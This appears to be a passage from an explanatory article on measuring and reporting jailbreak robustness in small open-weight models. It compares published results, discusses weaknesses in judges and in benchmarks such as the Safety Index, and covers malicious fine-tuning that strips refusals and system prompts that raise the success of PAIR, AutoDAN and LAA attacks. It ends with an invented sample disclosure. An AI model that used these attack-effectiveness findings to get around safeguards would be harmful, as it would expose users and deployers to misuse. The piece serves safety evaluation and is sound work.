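| Harmless WildJailbreak prompts refused | 11.9 | 3.6 | 2.0 |

The model's results on HarmBench, which involve no jailbreaks, improved steadily, but the success rate of "Do Anything Now" prompts more than doubled. If the developers had published only the HarmBench results, readers would not have seen that increase. The change also had a benefit, because the model stopped refusing most of the harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks.

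How the answers were judged may account for part of the contrast. WildGuard classified HarmBench answers by whether they were harmful, but for the two sets of jailbreaks it checked only whether the model had refused. If later training taught Olmo to give harmless answers instead of flat refusals, it would do better on HarmBench and worse on the jailbreak sets. Some of the weakening was probably real, though. On StrongREJECT prompts using 37 jailbreak techniques, a different classifier scored how harmful the answers were, and Olmo's safety score fell from 93.5 to 88.1. StrongREJECT was also the only one of these tests the developers had not used while developing the model.

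Olmo 3 7B Think, the reasoning version, failed to refuse 76.6% of the "Do Anything Now" prompts, about three times the rate of the Instruct version. A warning about "Olmo 3 7B" would therefore have to specify the version.

### What the low rates may hide

Phi-4-Mini gave harmful content in 3.75% of its responses without a jailbreak and 1.25% with one. Microsoft takes this as a sign that the model detects known jailbreaks and becomes more cautious. But if the model is reacting to the jailbreak's wording rather than to the harmful request, an unfamiliar jailbreak could work much better. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* raises the same concern about developers who train models to refuse anything that looks like a known attack, and proposes testing refusals triggered by an attack's wording separately from those triggered by a harmful request.

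One way to test whether a model recognises harm is to give it harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak. In the Olmo comparisons, K2-V2, a model with 70 billion parameters, refused 99.6% of the harmful WildJailbreak prompts but answered only 5.7% of the harmless ones, so its high refusal rate evidently had little to do with recognising harm.

OpenAI's results for gpt-oss-20b depend heavily on the requests used in each test. With known jailbreaks, the model gave unsafe answers to 4.0% of requests about non-violent crime. In a separate set of difficult conversations, which OpenAI designed to resemble real use, it gave unsafe answers in 34.4% of those about non-violent illegal activity, even without added jailbreaks. The requests in the jailbreak test may have been much easier to refuse. OpenAI concludes that its two gpt-oss models are relatively robust to known jailbreaks. Shida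 and colleagues later found that a combination of techniques worked in five of seven categories, which doesn't contradict OpenAI's conclusion because the combination was new.

Google reports large safety improvements in Gemma 4 over Gemma 3 at every size, with few unjustified refusals. It ran the tests without safety filters. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) repeats these claims without figures. An outside study, *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026), supports the claim of improvement. Its automated search for varied attacks succeeded about 19% of the time against Gemma 2, 33.7% against Gemma 3 and 12.3% against Gemma 4.

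The same study found that attacks on Gemma 4 almost never succeeded in four categories of harm but succeeded 52.8% of the time for misinformation. Google's card lists five kinds of content that its safety policies aim to prevent, and misinformation is not among them. A report of "minimal policy violations" could therefore be accurate and still omit the model's main weakness. Attacks developed against Gemma 3 worked on Gemma 4 only 2.4% of the time, so a tester who reused them would have measured about a fifth of the success rate that a new search found.

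A developer can also describe the limits of a model's training without giving a failure rate. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), on the latest version of a Swiss open model, explains that its post-training aims at safety in "non-adversarial usage scenarios". This resembles Starling's warning. The developers used only three safety benchmarks to guide alignment and kept the rest as independent checks. Results for the earlier Apertus 8B show why a failure rate is also useful. In the Olmo comparisons, it failed to refuse 57% of the harmful WildJailbreak prompts.

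Microsoft was more specific about Phi-4-Multimodal, a relative of Phi-4-Mini that accepts speech. The company acknowledged that it had not trained the model against audio-specific jailbreaks, and its red team found the model more susceptible to persuasion and to manipulation of the context. For a newer model, *Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B Technical Report* (2026) describes training on adversarial prompts and automated tests for jailbreaks, but the rates it reports, 1.4% for text and 4.5% for images, cover content safety in general rather than jailbreaks specifically.

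### The Safety Index and other outside tests

Outside testers can run the same tests on many models. On 1 December 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis launched a Safety Index covering 56 models, with a separate ranking for those with open weights. The Index combines five evaluations (*Toward a safer future*, 2026). Four are adapted from public tests: FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench. The firm developed the fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, to check whether models still refuse under common attack techniques.

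The score combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless ones that it answers, and gives more weight to the refusals. If the score were a weighted average in which refusals counted for two thirds, a model that refused everything would score 67 out of 100, while one that handled 90% of each kind correctly would score 90. The harmful requests concern harms that nearly everyone condemns. This excludes questions that a model could reasonably answer, but it also means the Index doesn't cover bias, manipulation or privacy.

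Only one of the five evaluations in the overall score, AA-Safety-Adversarial, was built to measure resistance to jailbreaks. A model that refuses plain requests very reliably could rank well overall despite a poor result on that evaluation, so anyone interested in jailbreaks should look at that result separately.

Artificial Analysis runs open models on its own computers without safety filters, but reaches proprietary models through their developers' services, which may filter requests. An attacker would face the same conditions, but a proprietary model may score higher because of a filter rather than its training. The scoring rules can add to this advantage. On its own FORTRESS leaderboard, Scale Labs gives a blocked harmful prompt a harm score of zero but doesn't count a blocked harmless prompt as a refusal, so a filter that blocked far too much would lower a model's harm score without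 adding to its refusals. The Index uses its own version of FORTRESS, which may treat blocked prompts differently.

Two days after the Index, the evaluation company Arena published a test of 15 open models acting as agents, which can use tools as well as reply. According to 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report, Arena took 735 dangerous requests from real conversations and gave each one to every model five times. On average, the models complied in about 15% of runs, and they complied at least once in five runs with 28.8% of requests. If every request had the same 15% chance in each run, the second figure would have been about 56%, so here too some requests were much more likely to succeed than others. Some of the models are very large, and the requests were not jailbreaks, but publishing both rates would be just as useful for small chat models.

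In 29.5% of cases, a model in Arena's test refused only after it had used a tool. A judge that read only the final reply would have missed the tool use.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* defines its jailbreak rate as the chance that a single attempt breaks the model. Gray Swan keeps its test prompts private so that developers can't train on them. MLCommons reports results both with and without attacks. Across all the systems it tested, 11.08% of responses were unsafe without attacks and 18.65% with them. If its judge made errors as often as it did on labelled examples, even a perfectly safe model would appear to give unsafe responses 38% of the time. Both measured figures are well below that, so the judge's error rates on those examples evidently don't apply to typical answers in the benchmark.

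### The objection that anyone can retrain the model

Jailbreak rates may seem to matter little for a model that anyone can download. *Guardrails Under Test*, from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, argues that people can probably remove the guardrails from any open-weight model, and that its developer may then have no way to undo the release. A version of Gemma 4 12B without its refusals is already public. In *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, Skye and Eam (2026) gave an AI agent 12 hours and one graphics card to train safe behaviour back into this version.

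If attackers can remove a model's refusals, the more important measure may be how much harm the model could do without them. OpenAI tried to estimate this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025, using a method that its paper *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* calls malicious fine-tuning. The researchers used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. They also trained it to be as capable as possible in biology, with access to web browsing, and in cybersecurity, using hacking challenges.

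The retrained model did worse than o3, a proprietary OpenAI model that the company had already rated below its "High" risk level in both areas. Compared with other open models, it might add slightly to what people could do in biology. OpenAI used only jailbreak prompts to get past the other models' refusals and did not retrain them, so the comparison, if anything, understated what they could do. That makes it more convincing that gpt-oss added little. The model card reports these tests for the 120-billion-parameter version, so they are only indirect evidence about gpt-oss-20b, which is presumably less capable.

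(The model card describes this work under the heading "Adversarial Training". There the term means imitating an attacker who retrains the model, which is nearly the opposite of training it to resist attacks. Someone searching the card to find out whether OpenAI had trained gpt-oss against jailbreaks could easily misread it.)

Testing a model after malicious fine-tuning doesn't replace jailbreak tests. A company that runs a small model for its customers probably uses the weights as they come, or fine-tunes them for its own purposes. How capable the model would be after training in biology doesn't affect how it answers a customer who asks how to read a neighbour's messages. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025) tested eight open-weight models because weaknesses in a released model can affect the products that others build on it, and found vulnerabilities in all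 eight.

A low jailbreak rate does not show that a model is safe from misuse by someone who has its weights. For that threat, the Combating Terrorism Center's article proposes testing, before a model is released, how hard its refusals are to remove. Few developers of small models could afford a study like OpenAI's, but they could at least fine-tune their model on a small set of harmful examples and report the results.

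### The same model with another system prompt

Companies rarely run a chat model without instructions, but many jailbreak tests leave them out. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested how well results carry over when instructions are added. They used PAIR, AutoDAN and LAA to prepare attack prompts for 50 AdvBench requests on seven open models without any special system prompt. They then resent the same attack prompts with one of five system prompts added. Each system prompt described a personality trait, such as conscientiousness, and none was meant to affect safety. GPT-4 judged the answers, and a temperature of zero removed most of the random variation.

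| LAA success rate (%) | Llama 2 7B Chat | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added prompt | 2 | 88 | 90 | 98 |
| Openness | 14 | 84 | 82 | 100 |
| Conscientiousness | 58 | 76 | 86 | 92 |
| Extraversion | 16 | 80 | 38 | 96 |
| Agreeableness | 10 | 72 | 52 | 98 |
| Neuroticism | 44 | 72 | 72 | 98 |

In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one system prompt made the attack more successful. Telling Llama 2 7B Chat to be conscientious, for example, raised the success rate from 1 in 50 requests to 29 in 50. No trait was consistently risky, and the same prompt slightly lowered the rate for the other three models. Plain requests never succeeded under any system prompt, so a test without attacks would not have revealed the problem.

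Ordinary role prompts had similar effects. Against Llama 2 13B Chat, LAA succeeded on 14% of requests without an added prompt, 64% when the model was told to act as a philosophy tutor, and 4% when it was told to act as a performance engineer.

The success rate may have started at only 2% because the attack prompts were weak, and risen to 58% because the system prompt made it easier for weak prompts to succeed. Chu and colleagues reached 88% with LAA on Llama 2 7B Chat, though with different questions and probably a more thorough search. The increase would still matter to a company that had relied on the 2% figure.

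Park and colleagues propose reporting how much the rate varies, using the indicator

SSI = 1 − 2 · Std( ASR ),

where Std is the standard deviation of the attack success rate across system prompts, with rates written as fractions. For Llama 2 7B Chat the standard deviation is 0.20, so the indicator is 0.60. For Mistral 7B it is 0.95, only because nearly every attack succeeds whatever the system prompt. A high value is therefore good news only when the success rate is low. For most readers, the lowest and highest rates would be easier to interpret.

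System prompts are also a defence, and some models follow them less reliably than others. In one of OpenAI's tests, users tried to trick a model into writing a phrase that the company running it had forbidden. gpt-oss-20b resisted 66.1% of the time, while o4-mini, a proprietary model, resisted 91.2% of the time. OpenAI warns that companies may be less able to prevent jailbreaks of gpt-oss with a system prompt.

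### From a vague warning to a usable statement

A result of zero also needs a statement of uncertainty. The formula for repeated attempts works for n independent requests as well. The highest true success rate p that is still reasonably compatible with no successes is the one for which (1 − p)^n, the chance of failing on all of them, is 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If none of 50 requests produces a jailbreak, the 95% upper limit on the true success rate is 5.8%. With 200 requests the limit is 1.5%, and in general it is roughly 3 divided by the number of requests. The uncertainty is larger if many requests are near-duplicates, as in AdvBench. The limit applies only to the number of attempts per request used in the test, since more attempts can raise a rate of zero to a high one, as happened with Llama 2 7B Chat.

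Consider a warning that the developers "did not explicitly train this model against adversarial prompts, so it may be vulnerable to jailbreaks". With a few days of testing, they could replace it with something like the following, in which all the results are invented:

> We trained this 7-billion-parameter model to refuse plainly worded harmful requests, but we did not train it on jailbreaks. We tested it on HarmBench's 200 standard requests at a temperature of 0.8, with no system prompt unless stated. Ranges are 95% confidence intervals. The model complied with 6 requests (3%, range 1% to 6%) when we asked once, and complied at least once with 38 (19%, range 14% to 25%) when we asked 20 times. PAIR, with up to 20 rewordings per request and one final answer, succeeded on 84 (42%, range 35% to 49%). With the customer-service prompt we recommend, it succeeded on 110 (55%, range 48% to 62%).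 We used HarmBench's classifier to judge the answers. On 300 answers that people had also labelled, it missed 12% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 3% of the rest. For the tests without PAIR, we read every flagged answer and removed those it had wrongly flagged. The model also refused 20 of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts (8%, range 5% to 12%). We did not test ciphers, optimised suffixes or languages other than English. These results apply only to people who can do no more than send messages, because anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals.

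A company could use this statement to decide whether to add a filter to the model or limit repeated requests. Reading the responses by hand matters most for plain requests, where the judge's false alarms alone could produce a 3% rate. For PAIR without a system prompt, correcting for the judge's errors would raise the estimate from 42% to about 46%.

The ranges reflect only the uncertainty from testing a limited number of requests. They don't account for an attack designed specifically for this model, like the one that defeated the R2D2 model.
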